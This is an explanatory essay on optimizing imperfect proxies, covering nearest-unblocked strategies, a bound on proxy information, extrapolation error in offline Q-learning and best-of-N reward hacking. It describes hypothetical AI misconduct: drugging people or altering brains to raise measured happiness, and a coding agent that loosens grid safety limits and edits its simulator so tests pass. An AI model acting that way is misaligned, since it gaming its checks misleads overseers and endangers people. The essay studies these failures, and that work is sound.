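The limit restricts what the broom carries, but Mickey cares about water on the floor. If the broom can only carry buckets, restricting what it carries also restricts how much water reaches the floor, so the limit works. It fails when the domain includes ways of moving water without carrying it.

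Excluding the highest-scoring option often leaves a similar one on top, because similar options usually share whatever made the first one score highly. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* illustrates this with an imaginary AI that maximizes human happiness. At first the AI tells jokes and helps with the garbage. As its abilities grow, it thinks of giving people heroin, so the programmers subtract 100 points for that. The AI turns to cocaine, then to designing a drug that is not on the prohibited list, then to paying people to administer heroin, and then to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After enough patches, it goes back to helping with the garbage. Later, when the programmers can no longer edit it, it thinks of altering people's brains so that they produce their own opiates.

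Schmidhuber's reward has a similar history. His first version, in 1990, rewarded prediction errors, on the assumption that a large error left room to learn. Such an agent would seek out noise, which it can never learn to predict. A 1991 version rewarded improvements in prediction instead, which made noise worthless. The encrypted stream resembles noise, but the agent can get better at predicting it. Banning encryption would still leave Rayhawk's pseudorandom generator. Looks suggests weighting progress by the importance of the data, giving no weight to pseudorandom sequences and more to books or faces. But a device could encrypt a book the agent already knows, and the designer would have to decide whether the weight belongs to the scrambled text or to the book.

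Patches keep failing when nobody can check every alternative and nobody can state exactly what is wanted. If a rule forbids the center square in tic-tac-toe, anyone can check the other eight and confirm that none of them is equivalent to the center. Chess has far too many positions to check, but its rules define a win exactly, so a chess program doesn't need an endless series of patches to define winning.

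A different patch makes the score pass or fail, with 1 for at least four buckets of water in the cauldron and 0 otherwise, so extra water adds nothing. But Mickey's original program already used this score, and capping the score of an outcome doesn't limit the broom's effort. The expected score is the probability of passing, which the broom can still raise by adding helpers. If each added helper cuts the chance of failure to a tenth of what it was, the expected score goes from 0.999 to 0.9999 to 0.99999.

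Penalizing effort would help. With a penalty of 0.0001 per helper, the first added helper gains 0.0009 and is worth building, while the second gains only 0.00009 and isn't. But this penalty applies only to helpers, and diverting a stream carries no penalty until somebody thinks of it.

Mickey could also tell the broom to accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. Flooding the workshop meets that standard too, so the choice depends on how the broom comes up with plans. If some component favors plans that take up little disk space, a short plan like "leave the tap open" might come first. The broom might even build a maximizer, if that is an easy way to reach 0.999. (Drawing at random from good plans is another remedy, with its own conditions.)

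More general patches penalize all side effects. MIRI gives the example of subtracting from an action's score the number of things it disturbs in the broom's model of the world. This could work while the model is simple. Once the broom learns about gravity, it will calculate that moving anything disturbs every particle within reach, so every action gets the same penalty and the ranking is the same as without it. Measuring how far each thing moves, compared with doing nothing, creates other problems. For example, an AI that cured cancer would have a reason to make sure the patients died anyway, so that the death statistics stayed the same.

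In a comment on Arbital's entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano agrees that maximizing an explicit goal with ad hoc exceptions looks doomed, so he doubts that sensible developers will build such a system. Yudkowsky replies that their real disagreement may be about whether advanced agents will maximize anything over a rich set of options. He expects that even agents designed to do what people approve of would do this somewhere internally. If Christiano is right, the failed patches are a reason to choose a different design but are not evidence that it will fail.

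### How much a safe objective has to specify

A list of failed patches doesn't prove that the next one will fail. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a general result about how much information on V a designer must put into U.

Their model has a set of outcomes and a set of policies. An outcome can be as detailed as a complete record of what the agent will observe. The environment determines the probability of each outcome under each policy. The true reward V gives every outcome a number from −1 to 1, and the proxy U is the designer's approximation to V. Both are "consequentialist", meaning that they depend only on the outcome and not on how the agent brought it about. The designer fixes U in advance. The agent then learns exactly how the environment works and adopts the policy with the highest expected U.

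Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two baselines. The "contemporary value" is the best average true reward achievable by a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The "primordial value" is the best average true reward from a fully informed agent that maximizes a score unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot with a random score might rearrange the world beyond recognition. Marklund and colleagues expect the primordial value to be near zero and the contemporary value to be well above it. An average true reward is catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold T between the two values.

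This definition sets no minimum for the damage. T can be as high as the contemporary value, in which case a system slightly worse than the robot on the floor would count as a catastrophe. The word "catastrophe" fits only if the baselines are far apart, which Marklund and colleagues support with examples, not measurements. In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid's software, and its proxy rewards few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them and edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Random changes to the code would be much less dangerous, since hardly any would get through review.

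The last ingredient is attainability. The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which any policy could produce it, averaged over the environments the agent might be in. Let α be the attainability of the most attainable outcome. Theorem 1 states that if the agent's average true reward is at least T, then U must contain at least

(1/α) × D(T‖b)

bits of information about V. Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that goes with it, and

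D(T‖b) = T log₂(T/b) + (1 − T) log₂((1 − T)/(1 − b)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here the two distributions are for a coin that lands heads with probability T and a coin that lands heads with probability b.

### The toy proof

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a simple case. Each outcome is safe with a small probability b and attainable with probability α, all independently. Safe outcomes have a true reward of 1, and unsafe outcomes have a true reward of 0. Every policy leads to exactly one attainable outcome. A policy picked blindly is safe more often than an outcome picked blindly, which creates the gap between the baselines.

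Suppose we give every outcome a random ticket number from 1 to L, where L = 1/α, and then draw one number. Only the outcomes with that number are attainable. This is the same as making each outcome attainable with probability α.

The designer has to write U before the draw. After the draw, the agent picks the outcome that U ranks highest among those with the winning number. The designer therefore has to make sure U ranks a good outcome highest for every number. The agent's average true reward is the probability that the top choice is safe, averaged over all L numbers.

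Without information from the designer, each top choice is safe with probability b. Raising that probability to some higher value v takes at least D(v‖b) bits. Outcomes with different numbers are independent, so information about one number's outcomes doesn't help with another's, and the bits add up. Because D curves upward, raising all the probabilities equally takes the fewest bits. With b = 0.01 and four numbers, raising all four top choices to 0.5 takes at least 9.3 bits. Making two of them certain to be safe and leaving the others at 0.01 achieves about the same average but takes 13.3 bits. The minimum is therefore L × D(T‖b), which is the bound in the theorem.

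The general proof does not use the tickets. No outcome has an attainability above α, so the agent's choices must on average be spread over at least 1/α outcomes, all of which must be good enough.

The toy case also explains why a patch can look successful. After a failure, the designer knows which number came up, and fixing the top choice for that number takes only a few bits. This solves the problem as long as the environment stays the same, but if it changes, the patch has improved only one top choice out of L.

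### Working out the bound

Take a safety threshold of 0.5, a baseline term b of 0.01 and an attainability of one in a million. Then

D(0.5‖0.01) = 0.5 × log₂ 50 + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.99) ≈ 2.82 − 0.49 = 2.33,

and the bound is about 2.33 million bits. A choice between two options conveys at most one bit, so the designer would have to make at least 2.33 million such choices. That is a lot of work, but 2.33 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than many photographs. The text used to train a language model is vastly larger, though only some of it is about what people want.

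The result depends mostly on α. At an attainability of one in a trillion, the bound is 2.33 trillion bits. Lowering b from one in a hundred to one in a trillion raises D only from 2.33 to 18.9.

For the coding agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that millions or billions of terabytes might be required. They suppose that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that a sufficient list of alternatives might have millions or billions of entries. But D counts only the information needed to pick out a safe outcome, which can be far less than the information needed to describe it fully. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, picking one out takes fewer than seven bits, however long its full description is. With T at 0.5, D reaches a terabyte only if b is about one in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Perhaps safe outcomes really are that rare among all possible records, since most of those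 records are gibberish. But a designer could then exclude most of the gibberish with one short rule, which the theorem's assumptions don't allow.

### Similar outcomes and imperfect agents

Theorem 1 assumes that learning the reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. But real preferences about similar outcomes are related. Someone who objects to a flooded workshop will object whether the water is 10 or 11 centimeters deep, and regardless of which broom spilled it.

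Theorem 2 allows limited generalization by sorting outcomes into known groups. Rewards are the same within each group and independent across groups. The bound has the same form, but α is now the attainability of the most attainable group. If α is one in a thousand, the requirement in the worked example drops from 2.33 million bits to 2,330.

Marklund and colleagues argue that generalization is unlikely to help this much. They consider an environment without chance in which the agent can produce either every outcome in a group or none of them. A group is then no more attainable than a single outcome, so the bound doesn't change. This assumption is extreme, and the opposite one is that outcomes are attainable independently of each other. If each group contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the chance that at least one is attainable is about 63%,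 and the bound falls to 3.7 bits. Realistic cases lie somewhere between, and the theorem doesn't determine where.

The model also assumes an agent that knows its environment perfectly and finds the best possible policy. The broom didn't need to be that capable to flood the workshop, so the theorem leaves out some real dangers. The model doesn't describe present systems very well either. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then deploy the system with its parameters frozen, so it isn't explicitly maximizing a score when people use it. They leave open whether it might behave as if it were.

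Finally, the designer in the model specifies the proxy before the agent acts and cannot change it afterwards. Marklund and colleagues suggest updating the proxy as the agent works, so that the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of and the designer can respond to what it does. In the toy case, a designer who could answer after the draw would need to provide good information about only one ticket number. The agent would still have to ask before doing anything irreversible.

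### Goldilocks' Law

The other remedy in the paper is to limit how hard the agent maximizes. Let P₀ be a distribution that gives equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies. The agent chooses a new distribution P that maximizes

λ × (average U under P) − D(P‖P₀),

where D now measures how far P has moved from P₀ and λ sets the optimization pressure. The solution multiplies each policy's original probability by e^(λU) and rescales the results to add up to 1. At λ = 0 the agent stays at the baseline, and a larger λ shifts probability toward policies with higher U. A policy with zero probability under P₀ keeps it at any λ, so this method also removes some policies from the domain.

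Theorem 3, which Marklund and colleagues call Goldilocks' Law, concerns a designer who can convey only a few bits. However small that number is, some proxy within the limit and some λ above zero give the agent an average true reward higher than the contemporary value. The only condition is that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

The proof uses a proxy made by shrinking V and adding random noise independent of V. Shrinking V more makes the proxy less informative. As λ rises from zero, the average true reward initially changes at a rate equal to the average covariance between U and V across the baseline policies. For this proxy the covariance is positive, because the noise averages out and leaves a small multiple of V. A small enough positive λ therefore increases the average true reward.

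The proof shows that a useful combination exists, but it gives no method for finding the proxy or the right λ, and the gain could be tiny. It also doesn't guarantee that a given proxy will help at low pressure. Suppose P₀ assigns probability 1/4 to each of the four ways of filling the cauldron in the earlier table, including the overnight hose. The average V is −1.61, and the covariance between U and V is −0.36 because the hose has the highest U and by far the lowest V. Raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the average V to −1.94. Without the hose, the covariance is positive and a little pressure raises the average V. The designer can't tell which case applies without knowing V for the methods in the baseline, including any that nobody has thought of.

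## Q-learning from recorded data: the maximum over untried actions

Schmidhuber could write his reward down as a formula, but a system that learns by trial and error usually has to estimate each action's score from experience. Its estimates are reliable only for actions similar to ones it has seen. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, takes a maximum over every possible action each time it updates an estimate. If the system learns from a recording of someone else's behavior, that maximum includes actions nobody in the recording tried. Here U is the learned estimate and V is the reward the action would really lead to. The two can differ badly even if the designer chose the rewards perfectly.

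### The maximum inside the update

An agent in state s takes action a, receives a reward r and arrives in state s′. Q(s, a) estimates the total reward to expect after taking a in s and acting as well as possible from then on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor γ, a number below 1, so later rewards count for less. In a small problem, Q is a table with one entry for each state-action pair, while in a larger one a neural network computes it.

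After each step, Q-learning moves Q(s, a) part of the way toward the target

r + γ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′).

The Q-learning target is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action according to the current estimates. Taking the maximum implies a claim about every action in the next state, namely that none has a higher estimated value than the one chosen.

The target does not depend on who chose a or why, so Q-learning can in principle learn from anyone's experience, including a fixed record that a person or another program made earlier. Researchers call learning from such a record offline or batch reinforcement learning. It is attractive where trial and error would be expensive or dangerous, as in robotics or medicine.

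With a table, Q-learning converges to the correct values if the data covers every action in every state often enough. If the data lacks some action in s′, the table keeps its initial value for that action. A network instead estimates the missing value by generalizing from other actions and states. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named the resulting mistakes "extrapolation error".

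### A two-state example

This example adapts one from Fujimoto and colleagues. The broom's bucket is either full or empty, and the broom can tip it into the cauldron or refill it at the well. Tipping a full bucket earns a reward of 1 and leaves the bucket empty. Refilling earns nothing and leaves the bucket full. Tipping an empty bucket earns nothing and changes nothing. The discount factor is 0.9. The record comes from a skilled worker who always tips a full bucket and always refills an empty one.

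A worker who tips a full bucket earns 1 now and is back in the same position two steps later, so the value x of tipping satisfies x = 1 + 0.81x, which gives x ≈ 5.26. Refilling an empty bucket is worth 0.9x ≈ 4.74.

The learner also needs a value for tipping an empty bucket, which never happens in the record. If it assumes that tipping is worth the same in both states, its estimate is 5.26, which is higher than the 4.74 for refilling. Once the bucket is empty, the learner keeps tipping it and never earns another reward, even though every action in its record was the best one possible.

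So far the guess has affected only the final choice, because the targets used recorded actions. In ordinary Q-learning, the guess also affects the targets. Tipping a full bucket leads to the empty state, where the maximum now includes the guess, so the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5.26 = 5.74. That raises the guess to 5.74, which raises the next target to 6.16, and so on toward 10.

| State and action | In the record? | True value | Estimate, maximum over recorded actions | Estimate, maximum over both actions |
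|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, tip | yes | 5.26 | 5.26 | 10 |
| Full, refill | no | 4.74 | 4.74 | 9 |
| Empty, refill | yes | 4.74 | 4.74 | 9 |
| Empty, tip | no | 4.26 | 5.26 | 10 |

The data record exactly what happens when the learner tips a full bucket, yet its estimate for that action is now nearly twice the true value. The estimates stop at 10 only because the guess for tipping an empty bucket equals the estimate for tipping a full one. If a network scored the empty tip 20% higher than the full one, each round would multiply the estimate by 1.08 and add 1, so the estimates would grow without limit.

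A broom that could act would soon find the mistake. It would tip the empty bucket, earn nothing, and get a target of 0.9 × 10 = 9, below its estimate of 10. Once it learned to value the two kinds of tipping separately, more trials would bring the estimate down to 4.26. An overestimate can be useful to an agent that acts, because it leads the agent to try unfamiliar things. A learner with a fixed record cannot run new trials, so nothing corrects the error.

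The error also spreads through the targets to earlier states. With a discount factor of 0.99, an error 100 steps ahead on the path of highest-valued actions still adds 37% of its size to the current estimate.

In a real problem, some guesses will be too low, but these do less harm because they are less likely to be the maximum. As with any imperfect score, the action that scores highest tends to be overrated.

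### A learner that did worse than the agent it learned from

Fujimoto and colleagues tested how much this matters on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Its motor commands vary continuously, so a program can't list every action and compare them. They used DDPG, an algorithm that trains a second network, the actor, to output the action that the first network scores highest.

The experiments used three kinds of dataset. The first contained everything an agent experienced during a million steps of training, with a lot of random noise added to its actions so that it would try many things. A new agent then learned from this record. The second was a growing record from which two agents learned side by side, though only one of them acted in the simulator. The third contained a million steps by an expert, an agent that had already finished training.

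In all three experiments, the agent that only learned did much worse than the agent that acted, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. With the expert's data, it quickly began to choose actions the expert would not have taken and failed to learn the task.

The second experiment is the most informative because both agents used the same algorithm and data. The passive agent still did worse in every trial. When the acting agent overrated an action, it tended to take that action and record the disappointing result. The passive agent could overrate a different action that its partner never took. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the differences between the two agents' initial policies were enough to produce the gap.

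DDPG did learn from recorded data in two simpler tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching for a target with a two-joint arm. Each record held only 5,000 steps of entirely random behavior, but in tasks this small, random behavior covers most of what can happen. The failures on Hopper therefore seem to come from gaps in the record, not just from the lack of interaction.

### Why the highest score is often at the limit

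*Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025), which introduced the PARS method, reports where in the action domain the maximum of Q tends to lie. The researchers fitted Q to recorded data, using the recorded next action in each target, so fitting Q involved no maximization. They then trained a policy to maximize the fitted Q.

An action in these tasks is a list of motor commands, each with an upper and a lower limit. The table gives the average size of an action, measured from zero, as a fraction of the largest possible size.

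| Dataset | Recorded actions | Actions that maximize the learned Q |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one-legged robot | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Pen, robot hand turning a pen | 0.84 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, four-legged robot in a small maze | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| AntMaze, very large maze | 0.81 | 0.98 |

Networks built from ReLUs, a common type of unit, soon become linear outside the range of their training data and continue whatever trend they had at its edge. Suppose the recorded commands for one motor run from −0.6 to 0.6, and the learned score at 0.6 is 7 and rising by 2 per unit. If the score keeps rising in a straight line, it reaches its maximum, 7.8, at the motor's limit of 1. The true score might fall after 0.7 because the robot topples over, but the data include no commands above 0.6 that would show this.

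More motors make this more likely. Suppose a robot has eight motors, and the learned score is equally likely to rise or fall at each end of each motor's recorded range. The chance that it falls at all sixteen ends is 1 in 65,536.

In Yudkowsky's examples of edge instantiation, the maximum was extreme because the goal omitted something people value. Here the reward can be exactly what the designer wants, and the extreme choice comes from how the network fills in missing data. Adding layer normalization, a standard technique that limits how large a network's outputs can get, made almost no difference. The figure for Hopper fell from 0.95 to 0.94, and the others did not change.

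These measurements show where the maximum is, but not how well the actions there work. Although full power is sometimes the right choice, the record contains little evidence about actions near the limits, so a high score there is mostly a guess.

### Comparing fewer actions

One group of remedies changes the domain of the maximum. Mao, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, write the target in a general form,

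r + γ max over a′ in C(s′) of Q(s′, a′),

where C(s′) is the set of actions the method permits in state s′. Ordinary Q-learning permits everything.

The strictest choice permits only actions that the record contains for that state. In the bucket example, this leaves refilling as the only option when the bucket is empty, and the learned values are correct. Fujimoto and colleagues proved more generally that, in deterministic environments, Q-learning with this restriction finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions, provided the record contains what happened after every state it reaches. That policy is at least as good as the recorded behavior.

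This rule doesn't carry over directly to a robot, because a continuous state rarely occurs twice and the record usually contains only one action for it. The practical method, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), trains a network to generate actions like those in the data. BCQ draws ten candidates from this network, adjusts each by at most a fixed amount Φ, and picks the one with the highest Q-value. It imitates the data if it draws one candidate and makes no adjustment, and becomes ordinary Q-learning if the number of candidates and the size of the adjustments are unlimited.

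BCQ matched or beat the agent that collected the data in every task tested. When the data came from an expert, plain imitation did better than BCQ. Increasing Φ on the expert data lowered performance and made the value estimates less stable, as one would expect if larger adjustments let the agent choose overrated actions.

*EMaQ* (Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu, 2020) dropped the adjustments. It draws N actions from a model of the recorded behavior and takes the best. With N = 1, it estimates the value of the recorded behavior. As N grows, it approaches the best policy that uses only actions the model can produce. A larger N therefore gives rare actions more influence. An action with a probability of 1% appears among five candidates about 5% of the time and among 100 candidates about 63% of the time.

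If the value estimates were exact, raising N, the number of candidate actions, could never make the policy worse. In experiments with N between 5 and 400, five candidates were often enough to match earlier methods. On data from a random agent controlling HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, picking the best of five random actions at each step raised the total reward from about 0 to 2,000. But on datasets that combined mediocre and expert behavior, larger values of N tended to do worse. Ghasemipour and colleagues suspect errors in the value estimates, since with more candidates, the maximum is more likely to fall on an overestimated action.

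*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) avoids scoring unrecorded actions by replacing the maximum with an expectile, a statistic computed from recorded actions alone. Like an average, an expectile minimizes squared error, but instead of weighting all errors equally, it gives weight τ to values above the estimate and 1 − τ to values below it.

Suppose the recorded actions in a state are worth 0 and 10 and occur equally often. The expectile m satisfies τ(10 − m) = (1 − τ)m, so m = 10τ. It equals the average, 5, when τ is 0.5, reaches 9 when τ is 0.9, and approaches 10 as τ approaches 1. It can't exceed 10, so it never implies that some action is better than the best recorded one. Unlike a maximum, though, it depends on how often each action was recorded. If only one recorded action in ten is worth 10, the expectile with τ = 0.9 is 5.

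The network pools similar states, which provides several actions to compare even though each exact state may occur only once. A second averaging step keeps the method from overrating a poor action that happened to lead somewhere good. Finally, the policy learns by imitating the recorded actions, with more weight on those that score above the expectile.

Implicit Q-learning can still do better than any single run in the record. If one run shows a good route from A to B and another a good route from B to C, the values carry back from C through B, so the policy can join the two routes. Kostrikov and colleagues found that this ability mattered most in mazes, where methods that only evaluate the recorded behavior did very poorly.

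### Lowering the scores outside the data

The other group of remedies penalizes unfamiliar actions instead of excluding them. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added a term to the error that training minimizes:

α × (average Q of the actions the policy favors − average Q of the recorded actions).

Training can reduce this term by lowering the score of an action that the policy favors but that is missing from the data, or by raising the scores of recorded actions. If the policy already favors the recorded actions, the two averages cancel. In the bucket example, tipping an empty bucket scores 0.53 higher than refilling it, so a penalty that closes that gap restores the right choice.

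Their method, CQL, guarantees that if α is large enough, the learned value of the policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The guarantee applies to the policy's average over actions, so the score of a single action can still be too high. The proof also assumes that the recorded agent has some chance of taking every action in every state, so it doesn't strictly cover actions the agent would never take. In practice, the penalty still lowers the scores of those actions.

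PARS counters the learned curve's upward trend at the edge of the data. It generates commands 100 to 1,000 times beyond the motors' limits and trains the network to give them the lowest possible value, which pulls the curve down outside the data. Penalizing commands just past the limits instead made performance worse, apparently by distorting the scores of real actions.

PARS also multiplies rewards by a large constant and combines this with layer normalization. Larger rewards make the network distinguish more finely between actions, so raising the score of a recorded action raises the scores of distant actions less. A separate penalty keeps the policy close to the recorded actions, so PARS does not rely on corrected scores alone.

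On D4RL, a standard collection of recorded datasets on which a score of 100 represents expert performance, PARS averaged 81.6 across eight maze datasets, compared with 50.7 for implicit Q-learning and 40.8 for CQL. The researchers also added the two parts of PARS to implicit Q-learning. In one large maze, scaling the rewards raised its score from 45.4 to 60.4, and then penalizing impossible actions raised it only to 60.6. The small second gain is expected, because implicit Q-learning never uses the value estimates that the penalty changes.

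### What a narrow domain leaves out

Taking the maximum only over recorded actions leaves out good actions that nobody tried. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* illustrates this with a state in which the recorded actions form two clusters and the best action lies in the gap between them. A policy that reproduces only recorded actions will almost never choose the best one, even if the learned Q-value for that action is correct.

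A method can also be too restrictive when the data contain the best action. Suppose the recorded agent chose an action worth 0 nine times out of ten and one worth 10 the rest of the time. If a rule lets the new policy shift at most 0.2 of its probability, the average can rise only from 1 to 3. A rule that permits any action reasonably likely in the data lets the policy take the better action every time, for an average of 10.

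Mao and colleagues make this argument against methods that keep the new policy's probabilities close to the old ones, and they count CQL among these methods. They also prove an upper limit on how much such a policy can improve. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, the limit is 20,000 times the permitted shift in probability. Total discounted reward cannot exceed 100, so the limit rules nothing out unless the permitted shift is below 0.005. The simple example is therefore better evidence of the problem than the theorem.

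Permitting every action the recorded agent might have taken is less restrictive, but it requires an accurate model of that agent. Mao and colleagues instead permit any action within a certain distance of a recorded one. This distance is larger around recorded actions that turned out badly, where searching for a better action is more worthwhile, and smaller around good ones. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantile Q-Learning*, also consider it too conservative to use only recorded actions. Their method also uses actions from the new policy but deliberately estimates their values low.

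A stronger penalty isn't always better. *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the strength of CQL's penalty on a task in which a robot arm moves two cubes. At first, a stronger penalty kept more of the policy's actions close to the data and raised the success rate. Beyond some point, the success rate fell with no further gain in closeness. The setting with the highest success rate was not the one closest to the data. The paper's explanation is that a heavy penalty lowers all the scores together, which makes good and bad actions hard to tell apart.

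*Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) found a similar pattern with a different correction. Strengthening a fixed correction reduced overestimation but eventually hurt performance. An adaptive version cut a measure of overestimation by more than half, from 0.380 to 0.165, but raised success only from 0.490 to 0.515, which suggests that other errors were limiting performance by then.

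Narrowing the domain also makes the search easier. In *Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces*, Aouali and Sakhi (2026) study single-step decisions, such as which item to recommend, with up to a million possible actions. They show that, for several standard objectives, training can stall for a number of steps proportional to the number of actions, and the number of poor solutions where it can get stuck may grow exponentially. They recommend restricting the policy to fewer actions, but note that a careless restriction may exclude the best one.

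Leaving untried actions in the maximum does less harm when the agent can test its guesses about them. With 300,000 further steps in the simulator, PARS's average score in the mazes rose from 81.6 to 95.2, and its score in one version of the largest maze rose from 51.4 to 86.4.

### Results in 2026

Much current work uses OGBench, a benchmark of simulated robots. *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching* (2026) describes a common version with 50 tasks in ten domains, including mazes, cubes to move and button puzzles. The behavior was not recorded with any of the test tasks in mind, so a learner has to combine pieces of it to solve them.

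The older methods often fail here. *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) reports that implicit Q-learning succeeds 27% of the time on the first task with two cubes, against 97% for the paper's own method, and 0% against 93% on the third task. The new method's figures come from the best checkpoint of each training run, which inflates them. The new method also uses a different kind of network, so the gap doesn't measure how much performance is lost by restricting the domain.

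Parts of implicit Q-learning remain competitive on other tasks. IFQL keeps the expectile but chooses among several actions drawn from a model of the data. *Optimal Transport Q-Learning for Flow Policy Steering and Acceleration* (2026) compares ten methods, and IFQL had the highest success rates in two mazes with a humanoid robot, at 86% and 24%. On a task with two cubes, its success rate was 11%, compared with 74% for the best method.

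EMaQ's idea is also still in use. *Generative Value Classifier* (2026) compares two methods that both sample several actions and take the highest-scoring one, and that differ only in how they learn the scores. On the first task of the largest button puzzle, one succeeds 48% of the time and the other 22%. Neither exceeds 10% when there are three cubes to move.

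## Best-of-N selection: what happens as the number of candidates grows

EMaQ draws several actions from a model of recorded behavior and takes the one with the highest score. Developers use the same procedure, best-of-N, to improve the output of language models. A language model writes N answers to a prompt, a scorer rates each one, and the user sees only the highest-scoring answer. The scorer is usually a reward model, trained on human comparisons of pairs of answers to predict which answers people prefer. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, best-of-N uses the reward model only to rerank finished answers, so it works with almost any language model and requires no further training.

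The N candidates are the domain being searched, so a developer can widen it from one answer to thousands while keeping the same scorer and the same source of answers. Adding candidates can't lower the highest score, but the effect on the selected answer's true value depends on the scorer's errors.

### Half of the winning score

Suppose each candidate's true value V is a random draw from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scorer adds an independent error drawn from the same distribution, so the score is U = V + error. The errors average zero, so the scores are not biased toward any kind of candidate.

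The variances of V and the error add up to 2, which gives U a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.51, so the winner's score averages 2.51 × √2 ≈ 3.55. Since V and the error have the same distribution, each makes up half of that score on average, and the winner's true value averages only about 1.77.

| N | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Highest true value among the candidates |
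|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 |

The winner's score usually overstates its true value, and by more as N grows. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares it to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who overestimated the item's value. Random error is enough to cause it. If all 100 candidates had the same true value, the winner would still appear 2.51 better than average, entirely because of error.

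Halving every score would correct the overestimate but wouldn't change the winner, because the candidates would stay in the same order. The correction affects the choice only if the scorer is less accurate for some candidates than for others. If the error variance is 3 for an unfamiliar kind of answer, true value makes up only a quarter of its score on average. That answer would need twice the score of a familiar one to have the same expected true value.

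Selection still helps in this example. The winner's true value rises with N and is always about 71% of the value perfect scoring would give. Each added candidate helps less, though, because the expected maximum grows roughly as √(2 log N), and the 101st candidate has a one in 101 chance of beating the first 100.

### Errors with heavier tails

Large errors are extremely rare under a normal distribution. An error above 4 standard deviations is about 43 times less likely than one above 3. Under a power law, by contrast, doubling the size of an error always divides its probability by the same number, such as 8. This slower decline is called a heavier tail.

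The tail determines how far apart the largest errors are. Among 100 normal errors, the largest exceeds the second largest by 0.36 on average, and among a million by about 0.2. When the top errors are this close, differences in true value can decide which candidate wins. If errors instead start at 1 and follow the power law just described, the average gap is about 2 among 100 errors and about 45 among a million. If true values lie between 0 and 1, no difference in true value can close a gap of 45, so the candidate with the largest error wins. Its true value averages 0.5, the same as for a candidate picked at random.

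El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyze several such cases in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They show that when true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, exponentially distributed errors, whose tail lies between the normal and the power law, make true value rise and then level off. Power-law errors make it rise and then fall back to the unselected average. They calculate that even if the score has a correlation of 0.99 with true value, this decline can make it counterproductive to keep less than the top 14% of candidates, which is roughly as selective as taking the best of seven.

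How the tail of the errors compares with the tail of true value matters more than the tail of the errors alone. If true value has the heavier tail, exceptional scores mostly come from exceptional candidates, and selection keeps working as the number of candidates grows.

As long as the errors are independent of true value, the winner is on average at least as good as a random candidate, because a higher true value never lowers a candidate's chance of winning. Heavy-tailed errors can eliminate the benefit of selection, but they can't make selection harmful on average.

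### Errors tied to true value

Selection can do worse than a random pick only if the reward model's errors are related to true value. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is fluent, confident and dangerously wrong. Its true value is −5, but the reward model scores it 10. All other answers have normal values and errors as before.

| N | Chance of at least one dangerous answer | Winner's average true value |
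|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.03 |
| 45 | 4% | 1.27 |
| 100 | 10% | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −2.32 |

The average peaks near N = 45 and then falls far below zero, which is the average for ordinary answers. A developer who tried best-of-10 on 50 prompts would probably see no dangerous answers.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that stricter selection can lower the average true value of the selected candidates without limit. In their example, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of true value, but they have heavier tails for worse candidates. Measuring the average and variance of the errors would therefore not reveal the danger.

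Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine what happens when true value and error are related but both normal. Let a be the variance of true value, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. When selection keeps only very high scores, raising the cutoff by one point changes the average true value by about

(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

When true value and error are jointly normal, the expected change in true value per extra point of score is positive whenever true value varies more than the error does. If the error varies more, the change can be negative. For example, if true value has variance a = 1, the error has variance b = 4, and their covariance is c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers expected true value by 0.25. The sign is the same at every level of selection, so such a scorer is a bad guide from the start, and expected true value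 can't rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows.

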